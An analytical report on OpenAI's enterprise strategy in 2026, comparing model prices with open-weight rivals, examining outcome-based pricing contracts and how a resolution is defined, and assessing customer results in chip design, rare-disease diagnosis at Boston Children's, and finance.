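Open weights also protect a buyer if a host raises its price or withdraws a model, because the buyer can switch to another host. Artificial Analysis' *GLM-5.3 (Max)* lists 27 hosts for GLM-5.3. That freedom has limits, because Z.ai delayed releasing GLM-5.3's weights over cybersecurity risks and replaced GLM-5.2's permissive MIT license with its own. One Artificial Analysis page says the new license restricts commercial use and another says it allows commercial use without restriction, so a buyer should read the terms.

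A hosted closed model is simpler to use. The customer needs no chips and pays nothing when there is no work. OpenAI also supplies tools such as web search and code execution, though it charges extra for some of them. With open weights, the customer must check both the host and the model, because two hosts can run the same weights with different software and get different results. Artificial Analysis now measures how accurately each host runs a model. A customer who uses Luna through a simple interface may still be able to switch models. On the day of the price cut, Willison (2026) moved a demonstration website from a Google model to Luna because Luna had become cheaper.

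### Running GLM-5.3 on one's own machines

Self-hosting can cost less than any of these prices if the machines stay busy. GLM-5.3 has about 753 billion parameters and uses 40 billion of them for each token, according to SemiAnalysis. At one byte per parameter, the weights take up about 750 gigabytes of memory. That is more than two of Nvidia's GB300 chips can hold, so a company needs several chips to answer even one request.

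DeepSeek R1, one of the models in OpenAI's August chip tests, is similar in size and gives a rough idea of the cost. At its peak, a GB300 processed about 16,500 R1 tokens per second, or 59 million an hour. Owning and operating the chip costs an estimated $2.36 an hour, which works out to 4 cents per million tokens. For the same mix of eight input tokens to one output token, a million tokens cost 31 cents with Luna and $1.73 with GLM-5.3 from a cloud provider.

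Few companies can keep their chips that busy. A server with eight GB300s would cost about $450 a day at the same rate, whether busy or idle. It would become cheaper than buying GLM-5.3 from a cloud provider at about 260 million tokens a day. It would become cheaper than Luna at about 1.5 billion tokens a day, or 13% of the server's theoretical peak. At Luna's launch price, 290 million would have been enough. OpenAI's price cut made self-hosting much harder to justify on cost alone, although a company that reaches 1.5 billion tokens a day gets a better model than Luna for the same money.

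The real thresholds are probably higher. The $2.36 estimate assumes a large buyer with its own data centers, and a single engineer on $200,000 a year would more than double the cost of the server. Running at peak throughput also slows answers. Costs are harder to estimate for agents. SemiAnalysis' *GLM 5.3 744B · Performance per Dollar*, which compares the GB300 with AMD's MI355X, points out that most of an agent's request comes from the cache, so the cost depends on how much the system can store and how well it routes requests to the right machine.

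Companies that want privacy more than top performance can run a smaller Chinese open-weight model, such as Qwen 3.8 27B, whose 27 billion parameters fit on one data-center chip. Willison calls the model "truly astonishing".

Friar's claim therefore holds for a business that would otherwise buy GLM-5.3 by the token and whose work is easy enough for Luna, such as classifying messages or extracting details from documents. It does not hold for a business that can do the same work with GLM-5.3-Flash or DeepSeek's small model, unless Luna needs far fewer tokens. It may also fail for a company that keeps its own chips busy day and night. A lower price is of little use to a buyer that cannot send its data to OpenAI or needs to train the model further.

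### The comparison in December

OpenAI strengthened its position on price two weeks after the talk, when it released GPT-6 Luna on September 22. OpenAI's price list put the new model's cached input at one cent per million tokens, half the rate for the original Luna. Z.ai had not changed the price of GLM-5.3 by December 1, according to Artificial Analysis' *GLM-5.3*, which calls the model "particularly expensive" for an open-weight model of its size. Artificial Analysis' *GLM-5.3-Flash* likewise lists that model at its regular price.

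| Model | Input | Cached input | Output | Score on the current index | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | $0.10 | $0.01 | $0.50 | 23.5 | About $0.10 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | $0.15 | $0.03 | $0.50 | 28 | $0.58 |
| GLM-5.3 | $1.40 | $0.26 | $4.40 | 32 | $5.01 |

GPT-6 Luna costs the same as GLM-5.3-Flash for output and less for input, so it is now cheaper even in the comparison that Friar avoided. At three input tokens per output token, GPT-6 Luna costs 20 cents per million tokens and GLM-5.3-Flash costs 24 cents. DeepSeek's small model is slightly cheaper, at 17 cents, if its August price still applies. Customers who can wait up to eight hours for an answer get another 40% off GPT-6 Luna.

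Both GLM models score higher, however, and GPT-6 Luna may not be an improvement on the Luna that Friar was describing. Franzen (2026), in *OpenAI releases GPT-6 Sol and Luna models, slashing API costs*, reported that GPT-6 Luna beat its predecessor on benchmarks. Digital Matters' *GPT-6 Sol and Luna* (2026) came to the opposite conclusion, based on the only independent measurement available at launch. *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Sol and Luna, Cutting API Prices by 50%* (2026) reports OpenAI's claim that, at higher reasoning settings, GPT-6 Luna matched the factual accuracy of GPT-5.6 Sol for about a hundredth of the cost. OpenAI measured this with an internal test built from conversations in which users had reported mistakes, so the model could do well on it and still be worse at other work.

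Buyers can now also get an American model that is both cheaper and stronger than a Chinese one. Meta's Muse Ember scored 36 on the index in November, four points above GLM-5.3. At its second-highest setting, it still outscored GLM-5.3 at about a fortieth of the cost per task.

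## Contracts that charge for results

OpenAI is probably letting a few large customers pay only for completed work, as Friar said, but neither side has published a contract, a price or a customer's name. Other companies have sold AI customer service this way for some time. Their experience suggests it works best when both sides can easily agree on whether the AI did the job.

### What is known about the trials

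The first report came nine days before Friar's talk. The Information's *OpenAI Starts Letting Some Customers Pay Only When the AI Works* reported that OpenAI had in recent months begun offering some major customers the option of paying only when its AI completes a task, such as handling a customer-support conversation. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Lets Some Customers Pay Only When AI Performs* notes that the story cites a single unnamed source. OpenAI declined to comment, according to 机器之心's *OpenAI新付费方式* (2026), a Chinese account of the same story. Friar's remark, as Hu relays it, confirms that OpenAI is experimenting but adds no details.

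It isn't clear what OpenAI is selling under these contracts. It might supply a finished support agent, or only the model, with the customer building the rest. If it supplies only the model, many failures would come from the customer's own software or out-of-date help pages, and OpenAI would be taking a risk it could not control.

OpenAI does not appear to have announced terms or named a customer since then. Its best-documented large contract from that week charges by usage. On September 10, the US General Services Administration, which buys for federal agencies, said OpenAI was ending a pilot in which agencies paid $1 a year. Under the new agreement, agencies pay half the standard usage rates and no license fee, according to 金融界's *OpenAI结束每年1美元政府试点 转用量定价联邦雇员享五折* (2026).

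Friar had been considering the idea for almost two years. She told an interviewer that OpenAI could one day charge by the value customers receive, according to The Star's *OpenAI CFO thinks business users will pay thousands monthly for AI tools* (2024). In *A business that scales with the value of intelligence* (January 2026), she predicted that licensing, agreements based on intellectual property and outcome-based pricing would "share in the value created" as AI moved into fields such as drug discovery and energy. Hospitality Today's *OpenAI plans to take a cut of customers’ AI-aided discoveries* summarizes a report that OpenAI was considering taking a share of profits to which its AI had materially contributed, but had not settled how to measure the contribution.

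The trials described in August, such as charging for a resolved support case, are much more modest than taking a percentage of a new drug's sales.

OpenAI's chair, Bret Taylor, also advocates outcome-based pricing. Chang (2026), in *OpenAI chair says enterprise AI will shift from token costs to outcomes*, reports that Taylor predicted in July that corporate IT departments would focus more on it within 12 months. Taylor has a stake in that prediction because he co-founded and runs Sierra, which sells customer-service agents on those terms.

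### The cost of a successful task

Friar set out the reasoning behind such contracts in OpenAI's *A scorecard for the AI age* (2026), a blog post from July 17. She argued that finance chiefs should stop judging AI by the price of a token and look at what each piece of finished work costs them:

cost per successful task = full cost of the work ÷ number of tasks that met the required standard.

The full cost includes the AI bill, employees' time, human review, retries and rework. Friar suggests starting with one type of work, defining "done", and sorting the results by whether they are ready to use, need correction or need a person to finish them.

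Suppose a company uses AI to summarize 1,000 contracts. An employee who costs $60 an hour spends two minutes checking each summary and another ten fixing each one that is wrong. A cheap model costs 5 cents per contract and gets 60% of the summaries right. A more expensive model costs $1 per contract and gets 90% right.

| | Cheap model | Expensive model |
|---|---|---|
| AI charges | $50 | $1,000 |
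| Checking 1,000 summaries | $2,000 | $2,000 |
| Fixing the failures | 400 × $10 = $4,000 | 100 × $10 = $1,000 |
| Full cost | $6,050 | $4,000 |
| Cost per successful task | $6.05 | $4.00 |

The expensive model costs 20 times as much to run, but each usable summary it produces costs about a third less. Most of the cost of a summary is the employee's time, so a model that saves some of that time can easily make up for its higher running cost.

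Which model costs less depends on how expensive failures are. The cheap model would cost less if fixing a summary took less than about three minutes. It would also cost less if software could check the work and try again, as it sometimes can with code. With no employee involved and the same chance of success on every attempt, a success would cost about 8 cents with the cheap model ($0.05 ÷ 0.6) and $1.11 with the expensive one.

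OpenAI has a commercial reason to prefer this measure. Axios' *OpenAI's CFO pitches a new way to measure AI's value* points out that OpenAI's models are among the most expensive, and that many executives instead send everyday tasks to the cheapest model that can handle them and save frontier models for the hardest work. Friar's post allows for this approach by recommending Luna for fast, high-volume jobs. But her September comparison of Luna with GLM-5.3 falls short of her own standard because it considered only price.

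### Who pays for failures

When a company pays by the token, it pays for failed attempts as well as successful ones. With a price per result, the seller pays for the failures. If each attempt costs the seller c and a share p of attempts leads to a charge, the seller needs on average 1/p attempts for each result it can bill, so

break-even price per result = c ÷ p.

The table assumes 1,000 support conversations that cost the seller 30 cents each. It compares charging 40 cents per conversation with charging 99 cents per resolved conversation.

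| Share resolved | Buyer's cost per resolution at 40 cents a conversation | Seller's gross profit at 40 cents a conversation | Seller's gross profit at 99 cents a resolution | Seller's break-even price per resolution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | $0.57 | $100 | $393 | $0.43 |
| 50% | $0.80 | $100 | $195 | $0.60 |
| 30% | $1.33 | $100 | −$3 | $1.00 |

If the seller charges per conversation, it earns $100 however badly the AI does, and the buyer's cost per resolution more than doubles as the success rate falls from 70% to 30%. If the seller charges per resolution, the buyer always pays 99 cents for each one, and the same drop in the success rate eliminates the seller's profit. In return for this protection, the buyer pays considerably more at a high success rate than it would have paid per conversation.

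Contracts that charge for results protect the buyer only from the AI bill for failed attempts. TNW's *OpenAI has started letting some customers pay only when the AI works* says the seller absorbs that cost, but the buyer still pays an employee to deal with the unresolved case. The buyer also bears the damage if the AI confidently gives a customer the wrong refund policy.

Intercom, which makes customer-service software, took this risk when it began selling its Fin agent at a loss. It charged 99 cents per resolution although it expected each one to cost $1.21, according to *Outcome Unit Gross Margin Is the Test of Outcome-Based AI Pricing* (Rike and Buchanan, 2026). If the cost per attempt stayed the same, Fin's success rate would have had to rise by 22% to break even, for example from 45% to 55%. Fin later became profitable, and Intercom's chief executive compares its margins to those of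 ordinary software.

That history suggests why OpenAI might like charging for results. If the price of a result stays the same while computing gets cheaper, the seller keeps the savings, whereas competition has quickly pushed token prices down. A support conversation with 20,000 tokens of input and 1,000 of output would cost about half a cent at Luna's September price. The need to cover failures can therefore explain only a small part of prices of around a dollar per resolution, although TNW attributes them to it. Even if nine conversations in ten failed, the tokens for each success would cost about 5 cents. Sellers also have to build and maintain the agent, among other expenses, and they probably set their prices partly by what a human agent would cost.

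### When a case counts as resolved

Customer support is the natural place to start charging for results because a company can usually tell whether a case is closed, but sellers define a resolution differently.

| Product | Price per result | What the buyer pays for |
|---|---|---|
| Salesforce's Agentforce Help Agent | $2 | A conversation of at least two turns that ends without negative feedback or a transfer to a person, or with explicitly positive feedback |
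| Intercom's Fin | $0.99 | An answer the customer confirms, or after which the customer leaves without asking for more help; also some planned handoffs to a person |
| Zendesk | About $1.20 to $1.50 on committed volume | A resolution that an AI evaluation confirms within 72 hours |
| Sierra | Not published | A task the AI completes with no human involvement |

Salesforce, the largest seller of software for managing customer relationships, introduced its price per resolution in July 2026. It said at the launch that it would not charge if the customer asked for a person. Under the looser formal definition it later gave to Martin, in *Complete Guide to Agentforce Pricing Options*, a conversation that ends with a transfer to a person still counts as a resolution if the customer's final feedback is explicitly positive.

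Customers who stop replying are a bigger problem. If a customer exchanges more than two turns of messages with Salesforce's agent and then goes quiet, the case counts as resolved after two hours and the business using the agent pays $2. Martin asked whether that would include someone who closed the tab and went to a competitor. Salesforce's Prasad Raje replied that the company can't see why a customer leaves or what they do next. Intercom has a similar category called "assumed resolution".

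Assuming success is often reasonable, since few people tell a chatbot that it helped, but it can raise the real price above the listed one. If Salesforce bills a company for 700 resolutions out of 1,000 conversations, the company pays $1,400, or $2 each. If 100 of those 700 customers had actually given up, the company paid $2.33 for each real resolution and may still have to deal with the 100 unhappy customers.

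Sellers offer buyers some ways to check. Raje says that fixed rules keep disputes to a minimum and that Salesforce can provide transcripts of every conversation if there is a dispute. Transcripts can prove that Salesforce applied its rules correctly, but not that the customer's problem went away. Zendesk's evaluation checks for evidence of a resolution, though it relies on another AI's judgment. A buyer could learn more by counting how many "resolved" customers come back with the same problem within a week.

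Partial results are harder to price. An agent might identify a customer, diagnose a fault and collect the serial number before a technician takes over. Sierra doesn't charge for that work. Salesforce charges only if the customer's feedback is positive, even though it says its agent may have performed "many valuable activities". Intercom charges if the agent completes a procedure that the buyer designed to end in a handoff. It argues that some companies need a person at the end for legal reasons, and that the agent has still done what they asked. However, Intercom doesn't charge for a phone call if the caller asks for a person.

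Mansfield, whose firm advises companies on software contracts, recommends that buyers write the definitions, billing checks and dispute procedure into the order itself. Constellation Research's *Salesforce takes a run at outcome-based Help Agent pricing* predicts "haggling over definitions and fuzzy math".

OpenAI and its customers would find it even harder to agree on results for the long, complicated tasks that OpenAI wants agents to do. A buyer and a seller can reasonably disagree about whether a market analysis is good enough, and software that passes its tests may still contain serious bugs.

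### Credit, hard cases and uneven revenue

A company may also ask whether it would have got the result anyway. Some people who ask a chatbot how to reset a password would otherwise have found the answer on a help page for free. The problem grows when a contract charges for higher sales or lower costs, as some of Salesforce's custom contracts do. Salesforce's chief executive, Marc Benioff, hopes to charge a customer $2 for earning it $20 or even $40, 机器之心 reports. The payments company Stripe warns that such gains could come from the season, a marketing campaign or a change to the product. Without explicit rules for assigning credit, the two sides can end up arguing over whose work produced the gain.

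They could settle much of that argument by sending a random share of customers to the AI and the rest to the company's existing service. The company would then pay for the difference in results between the two groups. But it would have to keep the old service running, and a small business may have too few sales to distinguish a modest improvement from chance.

Cognition, which sells a coding agent, promises business customers up to $10 million in credits if the engineering work they receive is worth less than they paid. The two sides still have to put a value on the work, and the credits go toward more use of the product rather than a refund.

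Buyers and sellers also have reasons to be selective about cases. A company can answer simple questions with a cheap model and send only the difficult ones to an agent that charges per result. In the 30-cent example above, the seller would lose money if the share of resolved cases fell from 70% to 30%. The seller earns more if the agent handles many trivial questions or makes it awkward to reach a person. Salesforce responds that its fee depends on the user's feedback, so it has a reason to satisfy people, but this argument is weaker for people who leave without giving feedback.

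Minimum purchases and different prices for different work give sellers some protection. Salesforce sells resolutions in packs of at least 1,000, so the smallest purchase costs $2,000 at the list price. One version of Fin has a minimum of 50 resolutions a month, and buyers lose any they don't use. Intercom charges $9.99 when Fin identifies a promising sales prospect, ten times the price of a support case, and asks buyers with specialized needs to negotiate. OpenAI can protect itself more simply by offering the contracts only to customers whose work its models already do well. If it does, success in the trials would not mean that the pricing could work for everyone.

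Revenue also becomes harder to predict because it depends on how many cases customers have and how many the AI resolves, as Verdantix's *OpenAI Trials Outcome-Based Pricing, But SaaS Vendors Need To Be Wary* explains. A retailer may get far more support requests in December than in February, and a software update that lowers the success rate would cut the seller's income immediately. That would be awkward for a company preparing to sell shares, though the trials are probably still too small to matter to OpenAI's total revenue. Verdantix also expects these contracts to take longer to negotiate, because finance and legal departments have to agree on how to measure success.

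Outcome-based pricing is growing but remains a minority choice. Rike and Buchanan cite a 2026 survey by the investment firm ICONIQ in which 23% of companies building AI products used it, up from 18% six months earlier. Futurum Group found in May that 27% of software buyers preferred it, while 43% preferred to pay for what they used, according to TNW. A contract can also combine pricing models, and the data company Palantir has for years included fixed fees, usage charges and payment for results in the same contract.

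### What customers have gained so far

Friar already knew about the demand for returns behind these trials. In January, she described a "mismatch" between AI's abilities and the value companies were getting from it, Estrada (2026) reported in *OpenAI CFO Sarah Friar*. According to Axios, Sam Altman has said that cost is the second most common difficulty customers raise with him, after putting AI to use in their organizations.

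The best-known evidence comes from the accounting and consulting firm PwC (2026), which surveyed 4,454 chief executives in 95 countries and territories. Only 12% said that AI had both raised their company's revenue and lowered its costs over the previous 12 months, and CFO Dive cited that figure in its coverage of Friar's scorecard. The full results are less bleak than the 12% suggests:

| Effect of AI over the previous 12 months | Share of chief executives |
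|---|---|
| Higher revenue and lower costs | 12% |
| Higher revenue only | About 18% |
| Lower costs only | About 14% |
| Neither | 56% |

The two middle rows are derived from PwC's totals of 30% with higher revenue and 26% with lower costs. About 44% of the executives therefore reported at least one benefit. Another 22% said AI had raised their costs, though some of them may also have reported higher revenue.

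PwC measured executives' beliefs rather than their companies' accounts, and a chief executive may not know whether extra revenue came from AI or a new sales team. The survey covered AI from every supplier, and PwC published it in January 2026, before this year's much stronger agents were available. Few of the companies used AI extensively (only 20% applied it to a large extent in support services, for example), so many of the 56% may have had little chance to benefit. PwC found that companies with both benefits used AI more widely, but those companies may already have been better managed. PwC also sells advice on adopting AI, so it has an interest in concluding that companies need to do more.

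OpenAI had much better data for its own study. *How Organizations Use AI* (Chatterji, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) linked records from ChatGPT Enterprise, the version for large organizations, to the finances of about 400 US public companies that used it. The study compared revenue per employee with four measures of use. It found positive relationships with messages per employee and the share of employees active each week, but both were too uncertain to distinguish from zero. It found no meaningful relationship with tokens per employee or messages per active user after accounting for other differences between the companies.

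Forlini (2026), in the Fortune article *OpenAI’s 69-page report on ChatGPT enterprise adoption doesn’t address the biggest question*, took this to mean that "we still don’t know if AI helps you make more money". That conclusion is right, but the missing correlation is not evidence that AI failed to help, because the revenue figures come from before the employees began using ChatGPT, as Fortune later clarified. The comparison shows only whether companies that already earned more per employee went on to use ChatGPT more heavily.

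By contrast, a simpler comparison in the same paper shows that the companies that used ChatGPT most intensively tended to have higher revenue per employee, even after the researchers adjusted for industry and size. This is not evidence of a return either, because companies with higher revenue per employee were already more likely to buy ChatGPT Enterprise and may have had more money to spend on it. Three of the paper's five authors work for OpenAI, which paid the other two as contractors.

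OpenAI published a second study at the same time. According to the summary in OpenAI's *From assistance to execution* (2026), the top tenth of business customers by usage generated 8.3 times as many output tokens per active user as typical firms in June, up from 2.6 times in January. OpenAI treats this as an indication of how deeply companies use AI. It doesn't measure how much of the output was good, a weakness of usage figures that Friar had identified in her scorecard a month earlier.

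The General Services Administration says that 3.5 million employees used ChatGPT in the federal pilot and that the pilot saved $1.4 billion, or $400 per employee. 金融界 does not say how the agency calculated this. If the agency counted the discount from ChatGPT's normal price as savings, the figure does not show whether employees got more done.

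## Customer deployments in chip design, life sciences and finance

OpenAI's position differs across the three industries Friar named. In chip design, it has announced a specialized model, but no customer has reported results from it. In life sciences, researchers at a leading hospital used one of its general models to help find 18 confirmed diagnoses. In finance, several large companies use its general products, but there are few measured results.

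| Industry | What OpenAI sells | Named users or partners | Best available result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip design | General models; GPT-Synopsys, a specialized model in development | AMD, which is also an OpenAI supplier | Up to 14% improvement on an AMD design |
| Life sciences | ChatGPT and general models; GPT-Rosalind, a specialized model | Boston Children's Hospital, Thermo Fisher | 18 diagnoses in 376 unsolved cases |
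| Finance | ChatGPT Enterprise; Frontier, a platform for agents | Goldman Sachs, State Farm, BBVA, Morgan Stanley | BBVA's figure of almost three hours saved per user each week |

### The product behind the chip-design headline

The headline on Hu's story said that OpenAI "offers AI for chip design", but the story names no such product, and OpenAI does not appear to have been selling one that day. Chip companies could already use its general models. Three weeks later, on September 30, OpenAI and Synopsys announced that they would develop a specialized model called GPT-Synopsys under a multi-year agreement. Friar may well have had this model in mind, since companies rarely negotiate such agreements in three weeks.

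Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens sell electronic design automation (EDA) software, which turns an engineer's description of a circuit into a layout and checks it for errors. OpenAI will license Synopsys's tools to develop the model, and the two companies will share the revenue, according to the press release reproduced in Design And Reuse's *OpenAI and Synopsys Announce GPT-Synopsys*.

Today's chip-design agents generally connect a general-purpose model to electronic design automation (EDA) tools. OpenAI and Synopsys want a model that has learned to run the tools as an expert engineer would. An engineer might ask it to reduce a circuit's power use without slowing the circuit down. The model would run the software, interpret the report, change the design and repeat the cycle until the circuit met the target, then pass it to the engineer for review. Chip design suits this approach because the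 software measures the result of every attempt.

Customers will get the computing power, the model and the software licenses in one service hosted by OpenAI. The companies promise to encrypt customers' data and not to train the model on it. That may not satisfy all chip companies, because unreleased designs are among their most valuable secrets and some firms will not send them to outside servers.

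The announcement mostly describes future plans. It mentions "early technology engagements" with leading semiconductor companies but names none, and it gives no price, launch date or test result. OpenAI and Synopsys do not appear to have put the model on general sale by early December.

Synopsys is not working exclusively with OpenAI either. Two days before the OpenAI deal, Downing (2026) reported in *Synopsys debuts Autopilot platform for developing chips autonomously using AI* that the company has its own agent platform, Autopilot, with seven specialized agents that work alongside customers' own models. Synopsys planned to make Autopilot generally available by the end of the year. It had also announced a partnership with Nvidia in December 2025, which Synopsys (2025) described as "not exclusive".

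OpenAI has a looser connection with Cadence, whose ChipStack agent can run on OpenAI's GPT models or Nvidia's open Nemotron models. I-Connect007's *Cadence Launches ChipStack AI Super Agent for Next-Gen Chip Design* lists Altera, Nvidia, Qualcomm and Tenstorrent as early users. Any of these Cadence customers may have chosen a model other than OpenAI's.

In April, Cadence announced that it would also optimize ChipStack for Google's Gemini. It claims productivity gains of "up to 10X" in design, verification planning and debugging, according to Semicon Leaders Asia's *Cadence Design Systems and Google Cloud Partner to Advance AI-Driven Chip Design* (2026). Even if those tasks become ten times faster, the whole project speeds up much less. If they took 40% of the project's time, for example, it would still take 64% as long as before (60% + 4%).

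All three EDA companies now sell agents, largely built on Nvidia's technology, but their claims differ about how independently the agents work. Downing (2026), in *The state of agentic AI in chip design tools in 2026*, writes that the agents "all answer to older tools". OpenAI therefore needs an EDA company's cooperation more than the reverse.

### AMD and Jalapeño as sales references

AMD is the closest thing OpenAI has to a named chip-design customer. In its November post, OpenAI says it is applying the approach it used on Jalapeño to AMD's hardware, with "significant gains". According to a Japanese news report on the post, AMD's main GPU design improved by up to 14%. That figure is the best result and presumably applies to particular circuits, because a 14% improvement in a whole GPU would be extraordinary.

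AMD is also a supplier and partner of OpenAI. According to AMD, OpenAI expects its first AMD Helios systems to come online in the second half of 2026, starting a deployment that will reach 6 gigawatts. When the companies announced the deal in October 2025, AMD gave OpenAI warrants to buy up to 160 million AMD shares if the project met certain milestones. OpenAI therefore benefits from better AMD chips as a buyer and potentially as a shareholder, and AMD has good reasons to help OpenAI succeed. Adoption by a chip company without such ties would be a better test of whether the models are worth paying for.

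AMD was also already using AI design tools. In January, Synopsys (2026) quoted AMD's Brian Amick as saying that Synopsys's tools were reducing design time at AMD. A chip company that uses such tools needs to know how much OpenAI's models would add to them.

Jalapeño is a good sales reference because it shows that OpenAI's engineers trusted the models with a chip the company badly needed. Other companies' projects would differ in ways that affect the result. OpenAI's chip designers could work directly with the people who train the models, and they started from scratch with one main purpose. Most chip companies revise existing products and have to keep them compatible with older software. Their engineers may also have refined the same circuits for years, which leaves less for a model to improve.

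A chip company could test the model fairly cheaply by giving it a block its engineers have already finished. The company would then compare the area, power and speed of the two versions after layout, and count the hours its engineers spent on the model's failed attempts.

Friar's September 8 blog post also presents OpenAI itself as an example of a customer, saying that its research organization now uses 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labor. That shows heavy use, but an agent-workday could produce an important experiment or nothing useful.

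### Rare-disease diagnoses at Boston Children's

The first customer story in the same post is about "more than 40 diagnoses" at Boston Children's Hospital in rare-disease cases that had gone unresolved. The number comes from OpenAI's *Boston Children’s uses AI to unlock new diagnoses* (May 2026), which doesn't say how many cases the hospital examined, so readers can't calculate a success rate.

In a study published in NEJM AI on June 18, researchers from the hospital, Harvard and OpenAI reanalyzed 376 unsolved cases, and physicians confirmed diagnoses in 18 of them, or 4.8%. The rest of the 40 presumably come from other work at the hospital, for which OpenAI has given no comparable details.

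OpenAI's *Using AI to help physicians diagnose rare genetic diseases affecting children* (2026) describes how researchers prepared a file without identifying details for each case. The file contained the patient's symptoms in standard medical terms and a filtered table of genetic variants, usually with data from both parents. The researchers gave it to o3 Deep Research, a general OpenAI model that can search the scientific literature, and asked for the most plausible genetic explanation and the evidence for it.

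At least two specialists on the team then reviewed each candidate against the criteria that clinical laboratories use to classify variants. The team counted a diagnosis only after experts judged the variant pathogenic or likely pathogenic, a certified laboratory confirmed it, and the clinical team told the family.

| Group | Share diagnosed | Diagnoses | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early psychosis | 13.3% | 2 | 15 |
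| Neurodevelopmental conditions | 10.0% | 10 | 100 |
| Neuromuscular disease | 6.6% | 4 | 61 |
| Sudden unexpected death in children | 1.0% | 2 | 200 |
| All groups | 4.8% | 18 | 376 |

The highest percentage, for early psychosis, is the least reliable because it comes from only two diagnoses in 15 cases. The true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 2% to 40%.

Someone outside the research team had already made seven of the 18 diagnoses, but they were missing from the records the team reviewed. The other 11, or 2.9% of the cases, were apparently new to everyone. Finding the seven was still useful, because a diagnosis in another database does little for a doctor who can't find it, but a better record system might have found them without AI.

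In one of the new leads, an early-psychosis case, the model connected a run of poor-quality readings on chromosome 22 with the child's heart, immune and psychiatric problems. It suggested that a piece of the chromosome was missing, although the variant table did not list a deletion. Further sequencing confirmed the deletion. In another case, the team diagnosed a woman named Kyra shortly before her 28th birthday. She had first shown muscle weakness at nine.

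The researchers had first tested the method on solved cases. In repeated runs, it found the right gene and variant in 48 of 51 cases with various conditions, but the right diagnosis in only 45 of 57 neuromuscular cases. In *How AI Is Speeding Up the Diagnostic Odyssey for Rare Diseases* (Spichak, 2026), Catherine Brownstein, one of the hospital's researchers, described an early test in which the model appeared to get 19 of 20 cases right. When the team reviewed the twentieth, they found a second diagnosis that the clinicians had missed.

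The study had no comparison group, so it can't show how many of the diagnoses specialists would have found by reviewing the same files without AI. Medical knowledge had advanced since many of the cases were last examined, and earlier studies of similar reanalyses also reported single-digit gains. The reviewers could see how confident the model was, which might have influenced them.

The researchers also did not measure the time specialists spent on wrong leads. If two reviewers had each spent an hour on every case, the 376 cases would have taken 752 hours, or about 42 hours per diagnosis. At ten minutes each, the figure would have been about seven hours per diagnosis. A hospital deciding whether to adopt the method would need the actual figure, and would also need to watch for clinicians who trust the model too readily. Aranzazu Viñas, a researcher at the University of the Basque Country,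 told Spichak that AI's errors may be especially hard to detect in rare diseases, where the evidence is poor.

In its account of the study, OpenAI warns that no one, whether patient, doctor or customer, should take the results as a reason to diagnose disease with its models. Friar's post does not contradict that warning, because it credits specialists with finding the answers. But the post promotes OpenAI's business, and the best-documented part of its leading customer story is research that OpenAI says does not describe an intended use of its products.

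The hospital bought a secure version of ChatGPT, which staff use for research, clinical and office work. OpenAI says that more than 50 automations, including one that handles invoices, have saved about 60,000 hours, worth more than $7 million. That is the annual working time of about 29 full-time employees, valued at roughly $117 an hour. This rate is high for invoice processing, but the average may include clinicians' time or overheads. OpenAI describes the money as "redeployed labor", so the hospital did not necessarily spend $7 million less.

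### Models for biology and drug research

OpenAI also has a specialized life-sciences model, GPT-Rosalind, for work such as predicting how a genetic variant changes a protein. The Boston researchers did not test it, so the hospital's result is evidence for a general model and doesn't show that a specialized one would do better. OpenAI says GPT-Rosalind's abilities will need their own evaluation and access controls. The OpenAI Foundation is paying for the next stage of the Boston work, but that stage may not depend on OpenAI's models, because the hospital's planned genetics assistant is meant to work with any company's model.

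OpenAI's best-known laboratory results come from research partnerships. In 2025, it worked with Retro Biosciences, a company that studies aging, on GPT-4b micro, a small specialized model. The model redesigned proteins that turn adult cells into stem cells. In the laboratory, the new versions produced more than 50 times as much of certain stem-cell markers as the standard proteins. Sam Altman was a major investor in Retro, so Retro was not an independent customer either. In February 2026, OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks reported that GPT-5, connected to an automated laboratory, had lowered the cost of producing a protein by 40%.

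These experiments are stronger evidence than a survey of users because they measure something physical. But a drug company ultimately needs medicines that work in patients, and clinical trials take years. Dresser (2026) writes in *The next phase of enterprise AI* that Thermo Fisher, the laboratory-equipment company, is also a growing customer, but she gives no results for it.

### Banks and insurers

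In April, Dresser, OpenAI's chief revenue officer, also named Goldman Sachs and the insurer State Farm as new financial customers. So Goldman was already a customer when it hosted Friar's talk in September.

State Farm uses Frontier, a platform on which companies build and manage AI agents. Frontier connects the agents to a company's internal systems and controls what each one is allowed to do. OpenAI works with the consulting firms McKinsey, Boston Consulting Group, Accenture and Capgemini to put agents into large companies. A bank or insurer that buys Frontier gets general models and control software, with optional help from consultants, and none of it is specific to finance until someone adds the company's own data and rules. Dresser doesn't say what State Farm's agents do or how much they save.

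Longer-standing customers have given more detail. Morgan Stanley has said that 98% of its financial adviser teams use an assistant built on OpenAI's models to search the bank's research. The Spanish bank BBVA announced in December 2025 that it would extend ChatGPT Enterprise to all 120,000 of its employees, about ten times as many as before. It said that existing users saved almost three hours a week on routine tasks. That is about 7% of a 40-hour week, which is believable and would be valuable if employees used the time well. But the first users of a new tool are often the most enthusiastic, so the average could fall as the bank adds the rest.

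In February 2024, Klarna, a Swedish payments company with a banking license, said that its OpenAI-based assistant had handled two-thirds of customer-service chats in its first month and was doing the work of 700 full-time agents. Klarna expected the assistant to improve profit by $40 million that year. In 2025, its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, said that too much emphasis on cost had lowered the quality of service, and Klarna began recruiting people for the work again. It kept the assistant, which still handled most of the chats. The original figures may have been correct, but they did not include the loss of quality.

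### Selected cases and user counts

A seller's case report, such as one describing a confirmed diagnosis that specialists had missed for years, can show that the model can sometimes help. A buyer can also ask the hospital how it organized the work. But buyers can't tell from these reports what a typical customer should expect, because the seller chooses which ones to publish and customers with poor results seldom volunteer.

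A vendor that chooses which customers to feature can present an impressive case even when its product does nothing. Suppose 1,000 companies adopt a tool that has no effect, and their productivity changes at random, typically by 10 percentage points (one standard deviation). The best result would be a gain of about 32%, and that company might sincerely credit the tool. Friar writes that OpenAI's products reach 2.5 million businesses, so OpenAI has far more customers to choose from.

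The 25 million Codex users Friar mentioned avoid this problem because OpenAI did not pick them for their success, but a user count does not measure results. Dresser put the figure at 3 million weekly active users in April. If Friar's number is also weekly and covers the same product, its user base grew more than eightfold in five months. The figure also does not distinguish chip engineers from students. Friar's blog post does not include the 25 million figure.

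### Rivals and the price of specialized work

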